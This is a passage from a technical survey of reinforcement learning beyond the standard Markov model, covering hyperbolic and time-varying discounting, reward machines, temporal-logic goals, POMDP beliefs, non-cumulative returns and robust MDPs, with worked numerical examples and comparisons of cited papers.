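The naive agent does worst by its own present standards. A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.14 of reward now for a device that forced it to wait, whereas a naive agent would see no reason to do so. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening.

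A worst case for a naive agent is an environment where it can stop and collect 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current reward and the next one, and none to later rewards. At every step it prefers to wait once more, so it never collects anything.

Lattimore and Hutter model a sophisticated agent as a game between its present and future selves, each of which chooses one action. They look for a policy from which no self wants to deviate alone, and prove that one exists under mild conditions. There can be several such policies. In the waiting example, one stops at odd-numbered steps and collects 1/2, and another stops at even-numbered steps and collects 2/3. The first self would prefer the even-step policy, but in general it is unclear how the selves should agree on one.

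### When plans stay optimal

Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

An agent's choices stay consistent over time if and only if the ratios between its weights stay fixed as it ages. If the ratios are fixed, the weights are only rescaled, which has no effect on choices. Conversely, suppose the agent's selves at two different times disagree about the ratio of a later date's weight to an earlier date's. We can then offer a smaller reward at the earlier date and a larger one at the later date, with the ratio of smaller to larger between the selves' two ratios, and the selves will choose differently. In the hyperbolic example, a reward at step 6 has 6/7 of the weight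 of one at step 5 when the agent looks ahead from step 0, but only 1/2 when it reaches step 5. The ratio of 10 to 15 lies between these numbers, so the agent plans at step 0 to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 at step 5.

If a time-consistent agent's weights depend only on the delay, each extra step must multiply the weight by the same number, which gives exponential discounting. Strotz had proved this for continuous time. Other weights are possible if they depend on the date. For example, an agent can give a reward at date t the weight 1/t², with t counted from a fixed starting date. This agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but it never reverses a plan. Its optimal policy may depend on its age, so the policy may not be stationary.

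When the discount factor changes over time, an agent's plans are guaranteed to stay consistent only if its selves at different time steps all use the same sequence of factors. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies an agent that instead applies each step's factor to its whole future from that step. Its selves then have different objectives, so the paper treats the problem as a game between them.

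Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the agent's preferences at the first step, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, plus an arbitrarily small remainder. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore cannot cause endless procrastination.

Preferences in an AR-MDP do not reverse, because each multiplier is attached to a transition and stays the same as the agent approaches it. If waiting for the reward of 15 has a multiplier of 0.8, the agent prefers waiting to taking the reward of 10, both when it plans ahead and when it reaches the choice.

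### Learning hyperbolic values

Hyperbolic values do not satisfy an ordinary Bellman equation, because removing the first step changes the ratios between the remaining weights. Fedus and colleagues use the identity

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

The hyperbolically discounted value of a fixed policy is an average of its exponentially discounted values over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1. An agent can learn values for several discount factors with standard methods and combine them with suitable weights.

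The averaged values must all refer to the same policy. In the choice between 10 after five steps and 15 after six, the 10 is worth more at discount factors below 2/3 and the 15 is worth more at higher ones. Averaging the higher value at each factor gives 2.16, but no single policy is worth more than 2.14. An agent that chooses again at each step using its current hyperbolic values is still naive.

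Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic weights by uncertainty about the risk of dying, following a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. As before, a known and constant risk amounts to a constant discount factor. If the risk is unknown and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving for t steps is 1/(1 + kt). The agent should still keep to its plan, because surviving is evidence that the risk is low. With k = 1, an agent that has survived five steps has a 6/7 chance of surviving one more, so waiting for the reward of 15 is worth about 12.9. The reversal occurs only if the agent forgets this evidence.

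Their first experiment, Pathworld, fits this justification well because the agent makes a single choice at the start. Path i has length i² and a reward of i at the end, and each episode has a hidden risk of death. When the agent had correct beliefs about the risk, the hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor tested. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.975 still picked the best path. When the risk came from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

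The hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong learning agent of the time, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained an agent that learned the same range of values but chose actions using only one exponentially discounted value, and it did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning several values at once, which helps the network represent the game, rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

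### Combining different discount rates

Reversals can also arise when every objective is discounted exponentially. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

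| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| play for ever | 1.00 |
| work for ever | 3.00 |
| play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries, are time-consistent, and are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The lottery axioms and the indifference condition imply that the combined value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. When the same plans are evaluated one step earlier, discounting changes the part of this sum that depends on the plan to w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, the two sums can rank the same plans differently, which violates time consistency.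 This conflict does not arise if the discount factors are equal.

The agent can avoid the reversal by letting the weights change in proportion to the discount factors. After one step, the weight of play relative to work falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Playing again and then working is now worth about 2.98, less than the 3.00 from working immediately, so the agent keeps to its plan. To do this, it only needs to add one number per objective to its state.

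This makes the first self's preferences binding for ever. Pitis objects that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences and proposes "historical discounting", in which the weights gradually move back towards current preferences. At each step, the agent gives a share η to the inherited weights and 1 − η to the current ones.

He tests the proposal on a version of the example where preferences shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps before it starts playing once every ten, and the first self values the result at 2.635. With η = 1, it plays once and then works for ever, which the first self values at 3.2. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. The first self gives up only 0.095 of its best value, and later selves get the occasional play they want.

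## Rewards that depend on the past and states that are hidden

An agent that stores one number per objective, as in Pitis's example of work and play, is using state augmentation. This means adding a summary of the past to the state so that a memoryless policy on the larger state can be optimal. The method works for both rewards and transitions that depend on the past.

The complete history always works as a summary of the past because it leaves nothing out. But no history occurs twice in a run, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly as the run gets longer.

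A smaller summary of the past is sufficient if, together with the present state and action, it determines the probabilities of the next reward and the next state, and if the agent can update it from its old value and the latest transition alone. The larger model, whose states pair the original state with the summary, is then an ordinary MDP. If the summary takes finitely many values, the fundamental theorem gives a stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal policy for this model. In terms of the original states, the policy has memory because it also depends on the summary.

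To maximise its chance of finishing with at least 7, an agent at C needs one bit of memory to record which road it took. For other objectives, the agent must remember the running total of its rewards or the largest reward so far.

### Merging histories

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* summarises the past using the designer's preferences. Two histories belong to the same class if they end in the same state and the designer ranks all later policies the same way after both. Each class becomes one state of a new model, in which preferences no longer depend on the past.

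The two roads to C belong to the same class when the return is a sum of rewards, but to different classes when the aim is to finish with at least 7. With negative multipliers there are two classes, one for each sign of the running product.

Pitis warns that the new state set may be uncountable even if the original one is finite. That can happen only with infinitely many actions, since finitely many states and actions produce only countably many finite histories. But a countable set can be infinite. For example, an agent that must go left exactly as often as it has gone right has to keep a count with no upper limit.

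The construction is more useful as a definition than as a method, because to apply it a designer would already need to know how all later policies rank after every history. It also doesn't remove preference reversals. A hyperbolic discounter ranks later policies the same way whatever its past, so the construction merges all histories that end in the same state. The discounter still abandons its plan to wait for the larger reward.

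### Reward machines

In practice, designers usually start from a description of the events that matter. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give an early method that attaches rewards to logical formulas about the past, such as "the robot has just delivered coffee, and someone had asked for it". Their algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for each formula to be true now. "Someone has asked for coffee" is true if someone asks now or if it was already true at the previous step, so one bit replaces the whole record of requests. The algorithm adds such information to the states, which produces an ordinary MDP.

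A reward machine makes the memory explicit. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite automaton that changes its state in response to events in the environment and determines the reward at each step. The task "collect the key, then open the door" needs three machine states:

- "No key" changes to "has key" when the agent reaches the key. Reaching the door has no effect.
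- "Has key" changes to "done" when the agent reaches the door, with a reward of 1.
- "Done" ends the task.

Suppose the agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, with the door in cell 1 and the key in cell 5. The product of the corridor and the machine has 15 states, one for each pair of a cell and a machine state. Merging the five "done" pairs into one leaves 11. Two of these never occur, because the agent gets the key on entering cell 5 and is done on entering cell 1 with the key. The remaining nine states form an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.9, its optimal actions and values are as follows.

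| | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | right, 0.48 | right, 0.53 | right, 0.59 | right, 0.66 | – |
| Has key | – | left, 1.00 | left, 0.90 | left, 0.81 | left, 0.73 |

In cells 2, 3 and 4 the best action depends on the machine state, so no optimal policy can choose actions from the cell alone. An agent that learned from full histories would face 1,024 of them after ten moves from a single start.

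A reward machine can grow quickly when events may happen in any order. Collecting ten keys in a fixed order takes 11 machine states, but collecting them in any order takes 1,024, one for each set of keys the agent might hold. Reward machines also cannot express every reward. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, they can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe. For example, a machine with four states can count up to three visits, but no finite machine can count visits without limit.

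Since the designer wrote the machine, the agent can use it to learn faster. After each move, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues computes what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every machine state, and updates all the corresponding Q-values. An agent that reaches the door without the key therefore also learns how to reach the door once it has the key. Q-learning with a table still converges to an optimal policy, because these computed experiences have the same transition probabilities as real ones.

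A second method learns a separate policy for each change of machine state and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This can lead to a worse solution. In a building with two coffee machines, the policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearer one, even if using the other would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

Augmentation also helps a designer whose agent can follow only memoryless policies. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses this situation. In the entailment example, adding the earlier action to the state takes only one bit, and the designer can then reward action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2.

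### Goals in temporal logic

In linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", the key-and-door task becomes the formula "eventually reach the key, and eventually after that reach the door". The agent maximises the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. When the transition probabilities are known, a planner can translate the formula into an automaton, combine it with the MDP and solve the resulting product MDP, much as with a reward machine. The translation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but an optimal policy with finite memory always exists.

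Learning is harder. The usual "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee requires the learner, for any ε and δ, to find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this guarantee is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, while "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the fire" do not.

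Their argument uses two worlds that look alike. In both, the agent waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The worlds differ only in which action leads to the goal. Always taking that action reaches the goal with probability 1, and always taking the other never reaches it.

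Until the agent has left the waiting state at least once, it can only guess which world it is in. After N attempts, the chance that it has not yet left is (1 − p)ᴺ. A guarantee with failure probability δ therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p = 0.01 and about 16,100 if p = 0.0001. Because p is unknown, no number of samples is enough for every world. A time limit removes the difficulty. If p = 0.0001 and the agent has only 100 steps, even the right action succeeds about 1% of the time, so guessing wrongly makes almost no difference.

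Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on these worlds, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell. Despite the theorem, a designer can still get a learning guarantee for LTL goals if they know a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities or accept a deadline. Long-run average reward has the same weakness as LTL goals, since it too depends on events that may be arbitrarily rare.

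Discounting is another way to make temporal-logic objectives learnable. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a logic that gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 instead of judging it true or false. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true after n steps, where λ is below 1. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never fails. Suppose one action keeps the agent safe for ever and the other leads to disaster with probability 0.0001 per step. Under ordinary LTL, always taking the dangerous action scores 0. With λ = 0.99 it scores about 0.99, because the disaster usually comes so late. A learner that cannot tell the actions apart therefore loses little. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in which all the temporal operators are discounted.

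This guarantee applies to the discounted goal, which can favour a different policy from the ordinary formula. With λ = 0.9, a 60% chance of reaching the goal in one step scores 0.54 on average, while certain arrival after seven steps scores 0.48. An agent with the discounted goal therefore takes the gamble, although the certain route is optimal under the ordinary formula. Discounting also treats entering a fire late as nearly harmless, which someone who wrote "never enter the fire" may not accept.

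The memory a policy needs also changes. The score of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores. Suppose an agent should keep p true for as long as possible and also make it false as soon as possible. If it waits k steps before making p false, its score is the lower of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ. The best k is 7 for λ = 0.9 and 69 for λ = 0.99, so the agent has to count further as λ rises. Alur and colleagues show that if all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine captures the formula exactly. With several factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, and they leave open whether an algorithm can always compute an optimal policy for a known MDP.

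### Hidden states and beliefs

All of this assumes the agent can see the state and detect the events that trigger the machine's transitions. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden and the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the state. The transitions between hidden states still have the Markov property, but the observations generally don't.

The sufficient summary here is the belief, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of all past actions and observations. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief in state s′ is

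b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where O(a, s′, o) is the probability of observing o if action a has led to s′. The sum predicts the new state, the factor O weights the prediction by how well it explains the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take the machine that is either good or worn, and suppose its owner can see neither its condition nor the earnings of a single step. After each step the owner examines one item, which is faulty with probability 0.1 if the machine is good and 0.5 if it is worn. The owner begins with a 0.2 probability of wear and runs the machine. A good machine wears out with probability 1/4, so the predicted probability of wear is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the item is faulty, the new belief is

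0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.2/0.26 ≈ 0.77.

If the item is sound, the belief falls to 0.2/0.74 ≈ 0.27.

The expected next reward depends only on the belief and the action, and so do the probabilities of the possible next beliefs. The beliefs are therefore the states of a new MDP, with the Bellman equation

V(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) }.

The fundamental theorem for finite models doesn't apply directly because there are infinitely many beliefs. Its proof still works, since the update is still a contraction and, with finitely many actions, some action always attains the maximum. So there is a policy that is memoryless and deterministic in the belief, and optimal from every belief.

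Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for finite horizons in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. Their result holds for any summary of the history that determines the next reward and the probabilities of the next observation. Given a policy that uses the full history, they construct one that uses only the summary and takes each action with the original policy's average probability given that summary. Both policies produce the same frequencies of summaries and actions at every step, so they have the same expected return. Szepesvári's argument with occupancy measures uses the same idea.

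The value of repairing the machine does not depend on the belief, and the best policy is to repair once the probability of wear passes a threshold. At a belief of 0.77 the owner should still run the machine, because running it once more and repairing at the next step is better than repairing now for any belief up to at least 0.8. The owner should repair after a second faulty item, which raises the belief to 0.96. An owner who could see the wear would repair at once, so hiding the wear lowers the expected return even when the policy is optimal.

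Exact planning can take a huge amount of computation. A plan for n steps is a tree that specifies a first action, then an action for each observation that might follow, and so on. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 plans for two steps and about 2.1 billion for five. Each plan's expected return is linear in the belief, and the optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions. Algorithms can discard plans that are not best for any belief, but in the worst case too many remain. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Keeping track of beliefs also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start.

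### Acting on the latest observation

A simpler agent might respond only to its latest observation. Suppose the agent in the corridor can see its cell but not whether it has the key. No deterministic policy of this kind completes the task from cell 3. If the policy goes right in cells 3 and 4, the agent reaches the key, turns back, and then goes right again in cell 4. Any other choice in those cells keeps it from reaching the key.

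An agent that tosses a fair coin in cells 2, 3 and 4 does finish. It takes 28 moves on average, 12 to reach the key and 16 to get back to the door, whereas an agent with one bit of memory needs 6.

The proof that randomising cannot help in the standard model assumes that the agent can change its choice in one situation without affecting its choices in others. Here the agent must follow the same rule in cell 4 on the way to the key and on the way back. Completing the task requires going right on one visit and left on another, so a fixed action always fails, while choosing at random sometimes succeeds. The expected return is no longer linear in the probability of each action, and the probability that maximises it can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

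### Learned agent states

An agent state is a summary that the agent learns for itself, intermediate between the full belief and the latest observation. Kar and colleagues give the agent a small set of internal states and two rules, both of which may be random. The agent uses one rule to choose its next internal state based on the previous one, the last action and the new observation, and the other to choose an action based on its internal state. Rewards and observations may depend on the entire history, so the method covers both hidden states and non-Markov rewards.

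Earlier methods often trained the memory to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues train both the memory-update rule and the action rule directly for return. After each episode, the algorithm changes the parameters to make each memory update and action more or less likely, in proportion to the rewards that followed. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and the agent can estimate the gradient without a model of the environment.

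The experiments compare this algorithm with two versions of a method that learns its memory by prediction. The five tasks include a maze with 11 locations but only 7 distinct observations, a machine with hidden wear, and a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees velocities but not positions. The new algorithm used between 3 and 8 internal states. Over ten runs of a million steps each, it had the best learning curves on all five tasks and the highest median score at its best checkpoint. The checkpoint comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because taking the best of 100 evaluations helps an algorithm whose performance fluctuates, and Kar and colleagues report larger fluctuations for theirs. The tasks are also small, so the results provide little evidence about problems that need a long memory.

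The convergence guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning with a table. The gradient tends to zero, but the resulting policy may be far from optimal. In the corridor, suppose the internal state doesn't depend on whether the agent has the key, and the action rule doesn't depend on the internal state. Improving only the internal state then has no effect because no action depends on it, and making actions depend on it doesn't help while it contains nothing relevant. If the action rule is already the best possible coin toss, the gradient is zero, even though a policy that finishes in 6 moves exists. Training from random initial parameters is unlikely to start exactly at such a point, but it can be slow nearby. A designer who knows that the key matters can avoid the problem by including in the state whether the agent has it.

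## Other operations inside the Bellman equation: maximum, minimum and worst case

Adding memory to the state does not change the Bellman equation, since the agent still adds the next reward to the average value of what follows. A designer can also replace the addition or the average with another operation. A route through a data network is only as fast as its slowest link, so its value is the smallest reward along it rather than the total. A designer who does not trust the transition probabilities may want to plan for the worst case instead of the average.

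### Monotone updates that contract

Let H(s, a, v) be the worth of taking action a in state s if the next states have the values in the list v. In the standard model, H is the average of r + γv(s′). Eric Denardo showed in 1967 that the main results about optimal policies need only two properties of H, and Bertsekas later developed this approach into a general theory, abstract dynamic programming. The properties are:

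- Monotonicity: raising the values in v never lowers H(s, a, v).
- Contraction: if two lists of values differ by at most d in every state, the resulting values of H differ by at most λd, for some fixed λ below 1.

As in the standard model, the contraction guarantees that the equation V(s) = maxₐ H(s, a, V) has exactly one solution and that value iteration converges to it. No stationary policy does better than V in any state, because updating V with that policy's actions cannot raise any value, and by monotonicity neither can repeating the update. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state attains V, so it is uniformly optimal.

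The argument requires monotonicity but doesn't use the linearity of expectation. A multiplier of −1 violates monotonicity, so an agent with negative multipliers has to remember a sign.

The theorem ranks policies by the values that the recursion assigns to them, which may not equal the expected return the designer has in mind. For maxima and minima, whether they are equal depends on whether the environment involves chance.

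### The best or worst reward on a path

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) replaces the addition in Q-learning with another operation g, so the target becomes g(r, γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)). The updates converge if a change in g's second argument never changes its result by a larger amount. If g also never decreases when its second argument increases, and rewards and transitions are deterministic, the resulting policy is optimal. The minimum and the maximum meet both conditions on g.

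Suppose a packet can reach its destination from node A at a rate of 3 and from node B at a rate of 4. The link to A carries 10 and the link to B carries 3.5. The route through A is worth min(10, 3) = 3 and the route through B is worth min(3.5, 4) = 3.5, so the packet should go through B. Adding the rates instead of taking the minimum would favour A.

The discount factor can distort such comparisons. With γ = 0.9, a route of three links that each carry 5 scores 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so it ranks below a single link that carries 4.1. But without discounting, the update is not a contraction. If the agent can go round a loop with a reward of 5 at every step, the equation V = min(5, V) holds for every V up to 5. A limit on the number of steps avoids both problems. Cui and Yu note that discounting is useful when negative rewards represent failures, since it encourages the agent to postpone them.

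Experiments tested the minimum on pole balancing, the Atari game Breakout and two routing problems. In the games, the agents performed competitively but used different strategies from the usual ones. In wireless routing, learning was faster and more stable than with an earlier method that estimated values from complete runs.

The maximum suits searches in which only the best find counts, such as drug discovery. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares maximising the sum of rewards with maximising the largest reward on a small grid. Ordinary Q-learning moves along the bottom row and collects a total of 27.5, while the maximum version goes to the top row, which holds the largest single reward, 9, despite a penalty of 8 for crossing over. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*,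 extend this line of work to agents that must reach a reward threshold without crossing a penalty threshold.

### Returns that need several numbers

Some returns cannot be computed recursively from a single number. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead updates several statistics recursively and computes the return from them at the end. The mean reward requires the number of rewards and their sum, and the variance also requires the sum of their squares. For the mean, if a policy's next reward is r and the later rewards have statistics (n, S), the statistics from the present state are (n + 1, S + r). This gives a Bellman equation for the mean reward of any fixed policy in a deterministic environment.

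Finding the best policy is harder because the mean is not monotone. Suppose an agent at a fork can collect either one reward of 5 or ten rewards of 4. From the fork, the means are 5 and 4, so the single reward is better. If the agent started one step earlier and received a reward of 0 on the way, the means are 5/2 = 2.5 and 40/11 ≈ 3.6, so the ten rewards are better. No memoryless policy is best from both starting points. The optimality equation of Tang and colleagues assumes that there is a policy whose statistics are best from every state, but such a policy may not exist for the mean.

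Their experiments with a simulated lunar lander show how much the choice of return affects behaviour:

- With the discounted sum, the lander descended smoothly and used little fuel.
- With the discounted maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to land hard or fail.
- With the minimum, it came down cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust.
- With the discounted sum minus the variance of the rewards, it stayed in the air until the mission ended. Landing and crashing both bring extreme rewards, so avoiding both kept the variance low.

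The last result is a warning about penalties for variability. They discourage a large success as well as a large failure.

### The expected maximum

The two roads to C show why Cui and Yu's guarantee excludes chance. Let the return be the largest reward on the trajectory.

| Road taken | Return after the safe action | Return after the gamble | Expected return of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 0 | 4 | 7 or 0 | 3.5 |
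| pays 5 | 5 | 7 or 5 | 6 |

After the road with reward 0, the agent should take the safe reward of 4. After the road with reward 5, it should gamble, because it keeps the 5 whatever happens and only the possible 7 would improve on it.

A recursion with a maximum inside it does not capture this. At C it compares the safe reward of 4 with the gamble's average of 3.5, so it chooses the safe action after either road. It values the gamble after the better road at max(5, 3.5) = 5, but the expected maximum is the average of max(5, 7) and max(5, 0), which is 6. If the roads are equally likely, the recursion's policy has an expected return of 4.5. The best memoryless policy, which always gambles, gets 4.75, and a policy that remembers the road gets 5.

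According to Tang and colleagues, the first method for maximum rewards, from 2006, exchanged maximum and expectation in this way. No choice of rewards and multipliers on the original states can correct this error in general, because the expected maximum violates memorylessness.

Storing the running maximum in the state fixes this. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that works for any function of the rewards. The new reward at each step is the change in the function's value, as in the history-dependent rewards of Bowling and colleagues. The state includes the information needed to compute that change, so the result is an ordinary MDP whose expected return is the expected value of the function.

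| Return | Stored with the state | New reward when the old reward is r |
|---|---|---|
| largest reward | largest so far, h | max(0, r − h) |
| smallest reward | smallest so far, h | min(0, r − h) |
| product of rewards | product so far, h | rh − h |
| mean reward | sum and number of rewards | change in the mean |
| mean divided by standard deviation | mean, mean square and number of rewards | change in the ratio |

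When the return is the largest or smallest reward, the first reward stays unchanged. At C, after the road that pays 5, the safe action now gives 0 and the gamble gives 2 or 0, an average of 1. After the other road, the safe action gives 4 and the gamble averages 3.5, as before. Any standard method then finds the right policy.

Nägele and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the stored summary to have a fixed size. The median has no fixed-size summary when rewards can take arbitrarily many values.

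Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with the expected minimum of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. It should gamble after the 1 and take the 0 after the −1, for an expected minimum of −0.15. They report −0.5 for Cui and Yu's update. Their value for the gamble is −0.2, the average of min(r, 0), so they evidently counted the end of the process as a reward of 0. This makes the update look worse than it needs to. If the end does not affect the minimum, the gamble's value is 0.7 and the agent always gambles, for an expected minimum of −0.2. Memory then improves the result by 0.05 instead of 0.35.

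### Tests of the conversion

Nägele and colleagues applied their recipe to several larger tasks. A lunar lander penalised for its top speed reached better combinations of score and speed than one penalised for the sum of its squared speeds. In another task, the agent simplifies diagrams of quantum processes, and only the smallest diagram it finds counts. An agent that maximised the ordinary sum of rewards needed about twice as many training steps to reach the same performance, probably because the sum penalises an agent for ending with a larger diagram than the smallest it found, which discourages it from temporarily enlarging a diagram.

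On quantum error correction, the new objective improved average performance over training by 3% to 62% when the agent had to prepare particular quantum states, but made almost no difference when it had to discover codes. Learning started slowly when trajectories had many hundreds of steps, perhaps because an agent almost always receives zero reward until it improves on its starting point.

The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of success in finance, is an investment's mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Earlier agents maximised an approximation that can be written as a sum. Nägele and colleagues trained agents on the exact ratio, using 11 sector indices of the American stock market from 2006 to 2021. This raised the ratio from 10.51 to 13.33 in the training years. The improvement did not carry over to later years that the agents had not seen, where the ratio was 0.51,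 against 0.53 for the approximation.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own method, which leaves the state unchanged. Over five training runs, its mean test ratio was 1.12, against 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for the approximation. The standard deviations across runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively. The lead over the second-best method, 0.64, is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.54, so five runs are too few to establish which method is better. Chance affects every step in a market, and Tang and colleagues leave a full analysis of their updates under chance to later work.

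No single Bellman recursion gives the optimal Sharpe ratio for average or discounted rewards. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead presents algorithms that solve a series of ordinary MDPs, whose solutions lead to a global optimum under the paper's assumptions.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single list of transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst member of the set. If the worst case can differ freely between states and actions, the Bellman equation becomes

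V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Suppose returns are again sums of rewards, but the designer knows only that the gamble yields 7 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. In the worst case, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is less than the safe action's 4, so the agent should play safe. In the best case, the gamble is worth 4.9, and the two actions are equally good at a probability of 4/7. The road's reward is still added separately, so it does not affect the choice.

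The new update is monotone and, like the standard one, a contraction, so the theorem of abstract dynamic programming applies. The worst-case return can be pictured as the return when an adversary picks the probabilities. But the recursion gives this return only if the set of probabilities has a structure called rectangularity.

Under state-action rectangularity, the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state-action pair independently. The Bellman equation above is then exact, and some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Once these worst probabilities are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so memory cannot improve the return it can guarantee.

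**Separate choices for each state.** Under state rectangularity, the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state can depend on each other. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action reverses these probabilities. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, either action might always lead to the bad state, but an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them reaches the good state half of the time, whatever p is. Randomising helps because no single p is worst for both actions, so the worst-case value of a random choice is higher than the average of the actions' worst-case values. Memory does not help, because every policy reaches the good state half of the time if p = 1/2.

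The last step requires 1/2 to be a possible value of p. If p is fixed and the designer knows that it is either 0 or 1, one attempt reveals which, and an agent with memory can choose correctly from then on. The usual guarantee of a stationary optimal policy therefore assumes a convex set, which includes all mixtures of its members.

**Choices linked across states.** Suppose the designer has two candidate models and does not know which is right. In model A, the road to C always gives a reward of 5 and the gamble always gives 0. In model B, the road always gives 0 and the gamble always gives 7.

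| Policy at C | Return in model A | Return in model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| always play safe | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| always gamble | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| gamble with probability 5/7 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |
| gamble only after the road that pays 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The best policy needs memory because the agent learns on the road which model is right. Uniform optimality also fails for memoryless policies. An agent that starts at C should always play safe, since the gamble may yield 0, but a memoryless agent that starts before the road should gamble with probability 5/7.

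The following table shows which properties are guaranteed in each case.

| Structure of the set | Stationary | Deterministic | Uniformly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| state-action rectangular | yes | yes | yes |
| state rectangular and convex | yes | no | yes |
| not rectangular | no | no | no |

Value iteration still works in the rectangular cases, with an extra minimisation in each state. Without rectangularity, finding an optimal policy is NP-hard in general.

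A designer can restore the simple case by ignoring the links between states, but the resulting policy may be too cautious. In the example, the adversary could then combine the road that yields 0 with the gamble that yields 0, so the agent would always play safe and guarantee 4 when 7 was possible.

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because the return is linear in the rewards and the set of possible occupancy measures does not depend on them. With uncertain transitions, the balance constraints contain the unknown probabilities, so the standard model's linear programme no longer applies.

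### When the timing of news matters

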